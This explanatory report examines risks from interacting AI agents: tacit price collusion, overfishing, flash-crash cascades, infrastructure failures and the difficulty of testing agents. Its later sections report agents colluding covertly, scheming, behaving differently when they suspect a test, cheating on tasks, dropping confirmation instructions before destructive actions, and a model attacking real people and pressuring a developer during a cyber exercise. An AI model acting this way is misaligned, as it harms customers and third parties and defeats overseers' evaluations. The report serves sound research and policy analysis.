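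Agents can also avoid competing by selling different products. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents that could sell several products divided the market between them. Hammond and colleagues also list steganography, hiding signals in ordinary-looking messages, as a way for agents to collude.

Overfishing eventually hurts the companies that do it, but tacit collusion benefits the sellers' operators at their customers' expense. In the pump example, customers pay $3,000 a month more than they would at $39. This harm is also harder to notice than a sudden market crash, because customers who have never seen a competitive price may not realise that they are overpaying. The sellers do take on some legal risk. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official, who warned companies in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

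### Whether competition favours the unscrupulous

An agent that overfishes, exaggerates or quotes without checking can earn more for its operator, at least for a while. Competition could spread such agents, as operators copy whatever works for their rivals, if the agents earn more over the period operators care about. Operators would also have to be able to see what their rivals use and be willing to switch for the money, with nobody penalizing them for the harm.

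Willis and colleagues simulated these conditions. They gave each of 512 users an assistant based on one of three small models from 2025 and 2026, with instructions to favour either itself or its group. The assistants played games about shared resources and joint projects in groups of four or 64. Each user then compared their earnings with those of another user chosen at random, and tended to copy anyone who had earned more.

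After 2,000 rounds of copying, selfish assistants made up 81% to 91% of the population in the groups of 64, depending on the game. These groups scored 4% to 23% on a scale where 0% is the worst possible outcome and 100% is the best. In groups of four, selfish assistants made up 44% to 82% of the population, and the groups scored 57% to 91%.

One of the games shows why group size matters. Each assistant could put $1 into a common fund, which doubled the money and divided it equally among the group. A contributor in a group of four gets back 50 cents of its own dollar, but in a group of 64 it gets back about 3 cents. Small groups are also more likely to contain only cooperative assistants. If half the population is cooperative, about one in 16 random groups of four will be entirely cooperative, while a group of 64 almost never will be. The entirely cooperative groups of four earn enough for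 others to copy them.

The simulation left out loyalty to a brand, the cost of switching and any preference apart from earnings. The assistants were also anonymous and could not communicate. Willis and colleagues present the results as a sign of where imitation would lead, not as a forecast. Some evidence from real companies supports the assumption about earnings. Fish and colleagues cite Adams and colleagues (2026), who found that markups grew faster at firms that had adopted AI pricing. Higher markups give competitors a reason to copy the software, though they don't prove that it was unscrupulous.

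Better models may not solve the problem. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites experiments in which stronger reasoning did not reliably lead to cooperation. When Tewolde and colleagues had models play each game just once, the newer ones nearly always made the selfish choice. Only the older GPT-4o often cooperated, and it earned less than it would have if every player had been selfish.

#### When rules reverse the effect

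Tewolde and colleagues also simulated users switching to whichever models earned the most. Under the ordinary rules of the games, this switching removed most of the little cooperation there was. When the researchers changed the rules, the same kind of competition increased cooperation.

| Rule | Share of the possible gains from cooperation, before switching | After switching |
|---|---|---|
| One game, no extra rules | 7% | 2% |
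| Repeated games with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| A mediator that agents can let decide for them | 70% | 100% |
| Binding contracts | 80% | 100% |

A contract works by changing the rewards for selfish behavior. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets nothing, so defecting always scores higher. Suppose a contract requires a lone defector to give the other player 2 points. The defector then ends up with 1 point and the cooperator with 2, so each player does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. A mediator achieves something similar by announcing in advance that it will cooperate on behalf of the players who delegate to it, but only if all the players delegate.

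Reputation worked much less well. When agents changed partners every round but could see each new partner's record, they achieved 32% of the possible gains. When they could also see the records of that partner's earlier partners, they achieved 23%. The agents also cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record, so a good record brought little reward. Tewolde and colleagues could not test reputation under competition, and people may respond to reputation better than these models did.

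The agents mostly explained their cooperation as a way to earn more for themselves, so these results don't show that competition can favour agents with scruples. The agents would probably stop cooperating if breaking a contract carried no penalty. The software in the experiment enforced every contract automatically, but a purchasing agent dealing with a stranger on the web has no such guarantee. Repeated dealings also have a drawback. The prospect of meeting again makes agents cooperate in these games, but it also keeps the price of the pumps at $45.

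On the lake, the companies could agree to fine any agent that takes more than its 5-tonne share. Overfishing gains an agent 5 tonnes a season, so if inspectors catch every case, a fine worth slightly more than 5 tonnes is enough to deter it. If they catch only one case in four, the fine has to be worth more than 20 tonnes. All ten companies would also have to accept the same inspectors, including the two companies that profit from the lack of inspection.

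## How agent failures reach markets, infrastructure and public services

The companies on the lake mostly harm one another, but agents also act on systems that outsiders depend on. Suppose one of the manufacturer's 30 customers is a water company that needs its new machine to replace a failing pumping station. The supplier's misread stock list could leave a town without water, even though nobody there has dealt with an AI agent.

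Such harm can grow in ways that a mistake in a company's files does not. When one agent's sale lowers a price, other agents react in ways that lower it further, and this can repeat many times before a person notices the first drop. Some of the harm is also irreversible, unlike the error in the manufacturer's production schedule. For example, a pharmacy can't save vaccines that spoiled while the power was off.

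Services can also be linked without anyone realising. Suppose a water company relies on two repair firms, and each firm's booking agent is down 1% of the time. If the outages are independent, both agents are down together for about 53 minutes a year. But if both run on the same cloud provider, and that provider causes half of each agent's outages, they are down together for about 44 hours a year, so for most purposes the company lacks the backup it thinks it has.

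### Ordinary faults in complex, tightly coupled systems

Perrow's *Normal Accidents* grew out of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open while a light on the control panel suggested that it had closed. The operators were misled about how much water the reactor held, so they reduced its emergency cooling. The faults were each ordinary, and Perrow argued that two properties of the plant turned them into an accident.

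Perrow thought that systems with two properties, complexity and tight coupling, would eventually have serious accidents whatever their operators did. He called these accidents "normal" because he thought such systems were bound to have them, not because they were frequent. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot see. In a tightly coupled system, one event follows another quickly, leaving little time to intervene. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a cancelled lecture can wait until next week, while a dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. Perrow also doubted that extra safety devices would help much, because each one adds complexity. Other researchers objected that air traffic control and aircraft carriers have both properties but very few accidents, which they credited to training, backup systems and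 a habit of reporting small errors.

AI agents can add to both properties. A purchasing agent that reads web pages can react to anything anyone publishes, so it creates connections that nobody designed. If it also places orders without waiting for approval, it removes the overnight delay in which a person might have noticed a mistake.

### When selling causes more selling

Suppose many agents manage investments, and each sells a little when prices fall in order to limit its operator's losses. Let *f* be the size of the fall that each round of selling causes, relative to the fall before it. If *f* is 0.8, a 1% shock leads to a further fall of 0.8%, then 0.64%, then 0.51% and so on, all measured against the starting price. The total is

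1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 5

so the 1% shock ends as a 5% fall. If *f* is above 1, each fall is larger than the last, and the price keeps dropping until something stops it. At 1.1, the first ten falls add up to about 16% and the first twenty to about 57%. If each round takes a day, people have two weeks to respond before the price has dropped 16%. If each takes a second, they have ten seconds.

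The factor *f* resembles the reproduction number of an attack, except that each agent affects the next through the price, so the agents don't need to exchange messages.

A few agents can push *f* past 1. Suppose 100 agents of equal size each contribute 0.008, for a total of 0.8. Now suppose some of them sell five times as much after each fall, because their operators set them up carelessly or an attacker has hijacked them.

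| Agents out of 100 that sell five times as much | *f* | Total fall after a 1% shock |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 5% |
| 3 | 0.90 | About 10% |
| 5 | 0.96 | 25% |
| 7 | 1.02 | Grows until something stops it |

The other 93 agents sell exactly as much as their operators intended, but they are now responding to larger and larger price falls.

Agents can also raise *f* without selling anything, by withdrawing buy orders. The same sales move the price further when there are fewer buy orders, so if *f* starts at 0.8, losing just over a fifth of those orders takes it past 1. In real markets, *f* changes as the price moves. Low prices attract bargain hunters, whose orders reduce *f*, but it rises when frightened buyers withdraw theirs.

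### The Flash Crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes and regained almost all of them in the next 15 minutes. The official account is in *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures. Staff of the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates shares, released their main findings that September. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the official sequence of events at length and adds an analysis of who was trading.

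At 2:32 p.m. in New York, when traders were already nervous, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 "E-mini" futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it held. The value of an E-mini follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies. The company used a program that tried to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. It would try to sell 900 contracts after a minute in which traders exchanged 10,000, and 3,600 after a minute in which they exchanged 40,000. The program therefore sold faster when trading was heavier, even if the extra volume came from traders reselling the contracts it had just sold them.

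High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell very rapidly, and other intermediaries bought many of the contracts at first. But these firms avoid holding much at once, and Kirilenko and colleagues found that their combined holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts, or 8% of the planned sale. Other traders bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares, which spread the fall to the stock market. By 2:45:28 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. Buy orders remained for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day.

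At that moment an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Traders could still place and cancel orders, but no sales took place until an auction set a new price. Prices then steadied and began to recover.

Many individual shares kept falling. Accenture dropped from about $40 to one cent and returned to nearly $40 within four minutes. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. According to CME Group, which owns the futures exchange, the New York Stock Exchange had slowed trading in some of these shares, but orders then went to other trading venues that may have had fewer buyers and did not necessarily slow trading too.

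SIPRI, a Stockholm research institute that studies peace and security, cites the crash as a precedent for interacting AI agents. Its essay attributes the crash to escalating interactions between high-frequency trading algorithms and puts the cost at about $1 trillion. But Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders responded to price changes during the crash much as they had on the three previous days, although slower market makers did change their behaviour. The market could therefore collapse without the fast programs malfunctioning or escalating. Most of the lost value also came back within half an hour, though that didn't help anyone who had sold at the bottom.

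#### What remains disputed

The authorities later accused Navinder Sarao, a London trader, of contributing to the crash by spoofing, which means placing orders he intended to cancel. Sarao admitted this. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), his fake orders made up 20% to 29% of all sell orders in the E-mini market before he cancelled them at 2:40 p.m., just before the steepest fall.

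Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in a different paper also called *The Flash Crash*, think it highly unlikely that Sarao caused the crash. They examined every order to the millisecond and found that sell orders as far from the current price as his had almost no effect on later prices. They think the fund's sale and the nervous market are enough to explain the crash, but they cannot rule out that some programs were tracking distant orders and withdrew when his appeared.

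The fund's part in the crash is also in dispute. Fortune (2016) reported that the CME contested the official explanation. The data company Nanex argued that the fund's program never placed orders that would execute immediately, but another study that Kirilenko and colleagues cite found that half of its orders would.

The pause may not fully explain the recovery. Aldrich and colleagues noticed that reports of trades in a popular S&P 500 fund had been arriving later and later as prices fell. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the system began to label these reports as late, and the recovery started right afterwards. Buyers may have returned because they could trust the data again. Alternatively, the pause may have allowed the data to catch up, or the delay may have been only a symptom of heavy trading. Aldrich and colleagues describe this part of their work as preliminary.

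### How far AI agents resemble the programs of 2010

The trading programs affected one another through a price, without exchanging messages, and most of them did what their operators had intended. AI agents that share a market could do the same. In a simulation by Aldrich and colleagues, the chance of another crash depended on the ratio of fast traders who take up existing orders to slower traders who judge what a share is worth. AI agents could move that ratio either way. An agent that can read a company's accounts has reason to buy Accenture shares at one cent, a judgment the fund's selling program could not make. But if many agents run on the same few models, they may all misjudge the same situation, and the herding experiments described earlier suggest that some would follow the crowd.

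AI agents are also open to attacks that the older programs were not. Sarao could only mislead a trading program with false orders, whereas an attacker may be able to hijack an AI agent by putting instructions in a news article it reads.

A language model can take several seconds to reach a decision, however, so a crash among such agents might unfold over minutes or hours. That would give people more time to respond, if they could see it happening. In 2010 all E-mini trading took place on one exchange, which could pause it and later supply a record of every transaction. Exchanges also cancelled many of the most extreme share trades afterwards. By contrast, an agent that sends emails, deletes files and books lorries leaves its records with many companies, and nobody can cancel a delivery that has already gone to the wrong city.

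### Failures that pass between networks

In the Flash Crash, traders carried the fall from one market to another. Infrastructure networks can depend on each other more directly. On 28 September 2003, the shutdown of power stations in Italy disabled parts of the communication network that controlled the grid, causing more power stations to fail. Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2010) built a mathematical model of this process in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*.

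The model has two networks of equal size, one of power stations and one of communication nodes. Each station powers one node, and that node controls the station, so if either fails, the other does too. To keep working, stations and nodes must also stay connected to the largest surviving part of their own network. When a random set of power stations fails, the communication nodes paired with them fail, which disconnects other nodes from the largest surviving part of the communication network. Those nodes then fail, and so do their power stations. The process repeats until there are no new failures.

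Buldyrev and colleagues calculate that, when connections are random and each node has an average of *k* links, both networks collapse if the share of power stations surviving the initial failure is below 2.4554/*k*. When *k* is 4, this threshold is 61%, so losing 39% of the stations destroys both networks. A single network of the same kind would keep a large connected part until it had lost 75% of its nodes.

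The collapse is also abrupt. With four links per node, about 31% of nodes still work when the initial damage is just below the threshold, and almost none do when it is just above it. A single network shrinks gradually to nothing, which gives its operators some warning.

Hubs normally make a network more resistant to random failures, because a random failure is unlikely to hit one. In the coupled model, hubs make the networks less resistant, because a major hub may depend on a minor node in the other network, and minor nodes are easy to cut off. A large online marketplace has a similar weakness if all its agents check identities through one small company.

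This model's formula predicts that coupled random networks with fewer than about 2.5 links per node would break into pieces even without damage, yet the Polish grid averages about 2.4 and works. *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency* (Korkali, Veneman and colleagues, 2014) uses that grid to test a more realistic model. In a real grid, when a power line fails, the electricity takes other routes, so the next line to overload may be hundreds of miles away. Suppose five parallel lines carry 80 megawatts each and can handle 95. If one fails, the other four have to carry 100 each, which overloads them all.

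Korkali and colleagues removed 5% of the grid's nodes at random and varied how many of the rest were linked to a communication network. They tested three designs.

| What happens when one network fails locally | Effect of more links between the networks |
|---|---|
| Communication nodes have batteries and keep working | Smaller blackouts |
| Communication nodes become more likely to fail as local power is lost | Smaller blackouts |
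| Power equipment shuts down as soon as its communication node fails | Larger blackouts |

The links helped in the first two designs because the control centre could detect overloaded lines and reduce demand before they failed. Buldyrev and colleagues left this benefit out of their model. Korkali and colleagues regard the third design as unrealistic, since engineers try to avoid it.

Whether a service benefits from using AI agents therefore depends largely on what happens when an agent stops. A waterworks can gain from having an agent adjust its pumps if they stay at the last safe setting when the agent goes offline. If the pumps stop instead, every agent outage also interrupts pumping. But neither model covers an agent that stays online and sends wrong commands, and batteries don't protect against that.

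### A scenario: the wrong wind forecast

This cascade is hypothetical. Its first four steps adapt a case from *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), a study from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS. The case involves a power grid in which AI agents manage homes, trade electricity and assist control rooms. The last two steps extend the case to other services.

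On a cold evening, agents in a million homes in one region are set to charge cars when electricity is cheap. Other agents trade electricity for companies that pool the supply and demand of many homes.

| What happens in the scenario | What has been observed |
|---|---|
| 1. A forecast overstates the evening's wind power, by mistake or because someone tampered with it. | Forecasting errors are routine. |
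| 2. Trading agents expect plenty of power and sell. Others copy the falling price, news sites report it, and more agents react to the news. | Researchers have found herding among traders in energy markets during crises. Software that turns news into trades also exists. |
| 3. The home agents see a low price for 6 p.m. and all start charging at once. | Assumed. |
| 4. The wind does not arrive. Grid agents coordinate in a code of their own that suits normal evenings but not this one. Lines overload and the region loses power. | Overloads have caused real blackouts, and agents have developed such codes in experiments. Agents with this much influence over a grid are assumed. |
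| 5. Phone masts and data links lose power, and the control room loses contact with parts of the grid. | Power and communication failures fed each other in Italy in 2003, without AI agents. |
| 6. A benefits office's agent records people who could not reply to its messages as having missed a deadline. Other agencies' agents copy the record. | Assumed, although the AI Village agents stored and defended a false record on a much smaller scale. |

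The third step shows how harmless actions add up. No single home agent could make a noticeable difference to the grid, but if a million cars each draw 3 kilowatts at once, they draw 3,000 megawatts, roughly the output of three large power stations. If each car needs two hours of charging and the agents spread the charging evenly over eight hours, the load is only 750 megawatts.

A dishonest agent could contribute to the second step of this process. Darius and colleagues describe one that makes a few small trades to imitate the start of a trend, waits for others to follow and profits from the price they create. Agents that trade on the real cost of electricity would counter the trend by buying when the price fell too low. Darius and colleagues accept that well-designed agents would not follow a trend forever, but argue that even a short period of imitation could do damage. They also expect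 a mixture of imitators, contrarians and manipulators to produce repeated, unpredictable bubbles.

The fourth step seems the least likely at present. Human operators still run the control rooms, and Darius and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the presence of more powerful agents. But there are practical reasons to want such agents and to let them develop their own codes. In one system the study describes, agents learned when they needed to communicate, which cut their messages by 30% to 40% while keeping the grid's voltage at least as stable. The drawback is that security software works by spotting unusual messages, which are hard to identify in a code that keeps changing.

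Darius and colleagues explain mechanisms but do not estimate probabilities, which greatly affect how often a chain this long would reach its end. If each of the last five steps had a 50% chance of following the one before, about one bad forecast in 32 would lead to the final step. If each had a 10% chance, about one in 100,000 would.

The false benefits records could last for years, far longer than the blackout, which might be over in a few hours. Darius and colleagues discuss a similar danger in a separate social welfare case, where agents pass on an early misjudgement of a person until it works like an official score that no one designed and few people can contest.

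### What authorities have said

In June 2026, Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden warned that trading agents could amplify price swings if they reacted in unison, and that new regulation might be necessary (Constantin, 2026: *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*). Two days later, Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026) reported that the Bank was looking at ways to shut off AI-driven trading in an emergency.

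In November Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, also warned that trading agents could collude and could threaten liquidity, the ease of finding someone to trade with (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). Liquidity failed in 2010, when buy orders nearly disappeared. The committee's November assessment also covered payments and investment services. *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (Business Quarter, 2026) reported that the committee considered agents at different institutions that interact or respond to similar information. These warnings describe what agents could do, and most of the mechanisms are familiar from older trading software.

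In energy, Darius and colleagues cite a warning from Ofgem, Britain's energy regulator, about tacit collusion between pricing algorithms. This would be the same problem as the $45 pump, but in electricity, and it would do harm much more slowly than a blackout.

SIPRI's essay describes two states that use AI agents for cyberattack and cyberdefence. The attacking agent may learn that more aggressive attacks get further, while the defending agent may learn that counterattacking works better than blocking. If each response is 1.2 times as forceful as the last, the tenth is about five times as forceful as the first, though neither government has ordered an escalation. SIPRI also warns that agents running laboratory equipment could misunderstand one another about how to contain a dangerous pathogen. It presents both scenarios as possibilities and reports no actual cases of either.

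### Outages that agents cause or prolong

Groups of agents have already caused small outages. The competing web crawlers took code-hosting sites offline, and the agents in OpenAI's tests overloaded the package store they were using as a message board. In both cases the immediate cause was too much traffic.

In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026), who writes about software failures, predicts a more confusing kind of outage. Some engineers want AI agents to respond first when a service breaks down and to call a person only if they cannot fix it. Hochstein expects this to work in many cases. But agents can't make repairs without permission to change the system, and sooner or later they will misunderstand a problem and make it worse.

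Suppose ten servers share a website's traffic, each running at 85% of capacity, and an agent looks after each one. The agents all follow the same sensible rule of restarting their server if its load goes above 90%. One server develops a fault, and its agent restarts it. Its traffic moves to the other nine, whose load rises to 94%, so their agents restart them too and the website goes down.

An engineer who arrives at that point has to work out both the original fault and what ten agents have done since. Hochstein imagines people having to fight the agents as they keep attempting repairs that fail.

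## Why these interactions are hard to predict and test

The restart rule that took down the ten-server website could have passed a sensible test. Suppose the engineers had first tested it on 20 servers, each running at 85% of capacity. When one agent restarts its server, the load on the other 19 rises to 89.5%, just under the 90% limit, and nothing more happens. With ten servers, the load on the other nine rises to 94%, and the site goes down. The two cases differ only in the number of servers, which the engineers had little reason to think mattered.

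### Too many combinations

If 20 kinds of agent trade on a marketplace, they can form 190 pairs, 1,140 groups of three and over a million groups of all sizes. If each kind comes in five versions, there are 4,750 pairs and 142,500 groups of three. Testing every group of three in ten settings would then take about 1.4 million tests. This count leaves out groups with several copies of the same agent, although copies of one model made up nearly all the agents in the Hugging Face attack.

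Small changes in the settings can have large effects. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reviews 40 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. One of them measures scheming, in which an agent pursues a hidden aim by deceiving the people who oversee it. Removing a single tool cut the rate of scheming from 59% to 3%.

Testers can save a lot of work if most failures involve only two kinds of agent. 21 carefully chosen groups of five can include all 190 pairs. Software engineers use the same method to test combinations of a program's settings. But those 21 groups contain at most 210 of the 1,140 groups of three, so testers would probably miss a failure that needs three particular kinds of agent. The method also doesn't test for failures that depend on how many copies are running, like the one on the ten servers.

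### Rare failures and people who look for them

Suppose an agent completes 3,000 independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.1%. The trials therefore rule out higher rates with 95% confidence, but a rate of 0.1% remains possible. On a marketplace with a million interactions a day, that rate would mean 1,000 failures daily.

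In general, after *n* trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. To lower this limit to one failure a day, testers would need about three million trials without a failure, and they would have to start again whenever the agent changed. The trials must also be independent. If 3,000 trials consist of 30 scenarios repeated 100 times each, and the scenario decides the outcome, they count as only 30 trials and the limit is about 10%.

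Li and colleagues found that models with a clean record on one prompt injection benchmark can fail often on another. They tested 12 models on InjecAgent, with 50 trials each, and ten never fell for the attack. Fifty clean trials are still consistent with a failure rate of about 6%, but on AgentDojo, attacks against the same ten models succeeded between 50% and 100% of the time. Li and colleagues attribute the highest AgentDojo rates to very capable agents following every instruction, including the injected ones, but that doesn't explain why the same agents followed no injected instructions in InjecAgent.

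Random trials are even less reassuring when a counterparty is hostile. Suppose one wording in a million would persuade the manufacturer's finance agent to pay a false invoice. A test with 3,000 random wordings has a 0.3% chance of including one that works. A fraudster who tries 10,000 random wordings a day has a 63% chance of finding one within 100 days, and can then use it against every copy of the agent. After that, the number of failures depends on how many invoices the fraudster sends.

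### Counterparties that are unknown or change

The manufacturer can test its purchasing agent with suppliers it already knows. On the open web, the agent will also meet agents that did not exist during the test, and the results may depend heavily on which agents it meets. In BAD-ACTS, a benchmark that Li and colleagues reviewed, a compromised agent tried to manipulate the others in its group into harmful actions. It succeeded between 3% and 53% of the time, depending on the model and how the group worked, so an average over the tested groups would be a poor guide to how a new group would behave.

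Familiar agents also change. If each of the 20 kinds of agent on the marketplace is updated once a month, one of them changes every 36 hours on average. If the update dates are unrelated, a week-long test has about a one in 200 chance of finishing before any of them changes.

An agent can also become less safe without an update. The supplier's agent might learn that the purchasing agent tends to take the first offer, as models did in the simulated marketplace, and start quoting before it checks its stock. The purchasing agent has not changed since it passed the test, but it now deals with an agent that has adapted to it. Lasting memory can have a similar effect, because two copies of an agent that pass the same test may behave differently after a month of dealing with different customers.

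### Effects that take time

When two companies overfish the lake, every company still gets the catch it wanted for two seasons, and the collapse comes only in the third. A two-season test that scored agents by their catch would therefore have ranked the agents that destroy the lake above the others.

Agents can also become less restrained the longer they run. Li and colleagues write that the summaries agents keep to save memory can omit an instruction such as "confirm before acting", and they cite real incidents in which agents then took destructive actions against their users' explicit wishes. None of the 40 benchmarks tests for this. They also cite experiments in which models' refusal rates shifted by 30% to 70% once their input exceeded 100,000 tokens.

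After several incidents, OpenAI paused internal use of a model that worked on long tasks and built new tests from the failures it had seen. Doing better on the new tests led to safer behaviour in use, but the company could write them only after the failures had happened. It recommends that tests match the length and variety of real tasks.

### Scattered evidence and shared blame

When something goes wrong, several companies usually hold parts of the evidence. To trace the manufacturer's 30 broken promises back to the misread stock list, an investigator would need the customer-service agent's log, the production schedule, the purchasing agent's messages and the supplier's records, which the supplier may have no duty to hand over. In the Hugging Face case, the victim counted about 17,600 automated actions in its systems and had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its models were responsible,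 according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

Outside researchers have even less information. OpenAI acknowledges that outsiders generally cannot see how people really use a company's models, because the conversations are private. METR wants independent investigators of serious incidents to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. It expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. If a failure involved agents from four developers, investigators would need the same access at all four.

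Even with complete records, it might not be clear who was to blame. A common test is whether the harm would have happened without a particular agent's action. In the pump case, four agents acted in turn, from the one that misread the stock list to the one that made the promises. If changing any one agent's action would have prevented the harm, then all four are fully responsible by this test. In the case of the million cars that start charging at 6 p.m., the power lines would still have overloaded if one car had waited, so no home agent is responsible by the same test.

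The Shapley value, from game theory, is a way to divide the blame. If the agents join in one at a time, each agent's share is the proportion of all possible orders in which its arrival turns a safe outcome into a harmful one. In the pump case, all four actions are necessary, so the harm occurs only when the last agent joins. Each agent is last in a quarter of the orders and so gets a quarter of the blame, while each of the home agents gets a millionth by the same method.

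This division is often impractical because it requires knowing what would have happened with every possible subset of the agents. Four agents have 16 subsets, while 20 have over a million, and each subset would need many reruns because a language model can respond differently each time. The Shapley value also does not account for which agents could have known better. The supplier's agent had the stock list open, but the purchasing agent had no way to see it.

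Sometimes every step in a harmful sequence is permissible on its own. OpenAI therefore advises developers of long-running agents to consider where the whole sequence is likely to lead, as well as whether each action is allowed. This is harder when different companies' agents carry out the steps, because no company sees the whole sequence.

### Agents that suspect a test

Tests are useful only if agents behave in them roughly as they do elsewhere. Recent models often recognise that they may be in a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, tested before its release, considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*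 (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

A model that suspects it is being tested may still behave as it would have anyway. Anthropic looks for cases where the suspicion changes behaviour, using tools that read a model's internal activity and a judge that scores whether the suspicion shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the judge found such a link in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The scores don't show whether the suspicion made the model behave better or worse, and cheema criticises Anthropic for offering little or no estimate of that.

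Telling a model that it is being tested may change how often it cheats. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (November 2026), peralice gave models a task that invites cheating, with and without a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the sentence and 7% with it. The older Fable 5.1 barely changed, going from 57% to 53%. peralice calls these results very tentative. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task whose scoring had real flaws, so its good record on obvious traps may not carry over to normal work.

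Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found a gap in the other direction. They studied how six OpenAI-tested models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, and all six did worse in evaluations than in comparable real use. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference to its scores, but telling it what the evaluation measured changed them substantially, in opposite directions for correct and incorrect descriptions. The two experiments may be compatible, because peralice not only announced a test but also mentioned that the benchmark measured behaviour, which comes close to stating the objective.

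Agents can also make the opposite mistake and treat real people as part of a test. In 2026 AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network during an exercise, and gave it access to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes how the model pressed a real developer to approve harmful code.

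*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) recreated the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar results. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from the models' awareness of being tested.

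#### What this does to simulation results

Good behaviour in a simulation is weaker evidence of how an agent will behave in real use if the agent suspects it is being tested. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 1% of real interactions but never when it suspects a test, and it suspects one in 96% of trials. It would then misbehave in 0.04% of trials, and 3,000 trials would have a 30% chance of finding no failures. A million real interactions a day would still produce 10,000 failures. This example is pessimistic, because Mythos 5.2 did not necessarily change its behaviour each time it considered that it might be in a test.

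Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the agent mentions a simulation in its reasoning. The agent may wrongly believe it is in a simulation, as Mythos 5 did, or may be giving a reason that did not drive its choice.

Researchers can search an agent's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, but this is becoming less reliable. 凤凰网 reports that GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. Earlier models could only solve problems that would take the student about six minutes. A model that can reason this much without writing it down could recognise a test without mentioning it. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening, some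 faster than they expected.

Testing agents in groups makes the problem worse because one agent that suspects a test can tell the others. If each of ten agents in a simulated town independently has a 10% chance of announcing that the town is fake, there is about a 65% chance that at least one will. Agents can also spread mistaken beliefs about their situation. OpenAI's agents, for example, spread a belief about a scoring check that didn't exist.

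### What benchmarks cover

Nine of the 40 benchmarks that Li and colleagues reviewed concern groups of agents, and these nine have exposed weaknesses that tests of single agents could not. In AgentLeak, which covers healthcare, finance and other fields, checking only the group's final output missed 41.7% of privacy violations, because agents also shared private data in messages to one another. In SafeAgents, replacing a single agent with a team under a central coordinator raised the success rate of attacks on one set of tasks from 62.5% to 83.7%. In Colosseum, an AI model that read the agents' records could not reliably detect secret collusion, so researchers also had to measure how far the results fell short of the best available outcome.

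All nine benchmarks in the review run in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and give agents a limited set of tools. None tests how a failure spreads from agent to agent, or how groups of agents in real use change over a long period. Six measure safety without measuring usefulness, so an agent that refuses every request could score well. The review covers benchmarks published up to March 2026, and newer ones may have filled some of these gaps.

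Dealing only with agents that have good safety scores may not protect a company, because an agent's score depends on which benchmark is used. Li and colleagues ranked models on four benchmarks and found that the rankings agreed no better than chance. Kendall's *W*, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings, was 0.10. Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on AgentHarm, which tests obedience to harmful requests, and the safest on AgentDojo. Some disagreement is natural because the benchmarks measure different risks, but buyers who rely on different benchmarks could make opposite decisions about the same agent.

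### Simulated societies

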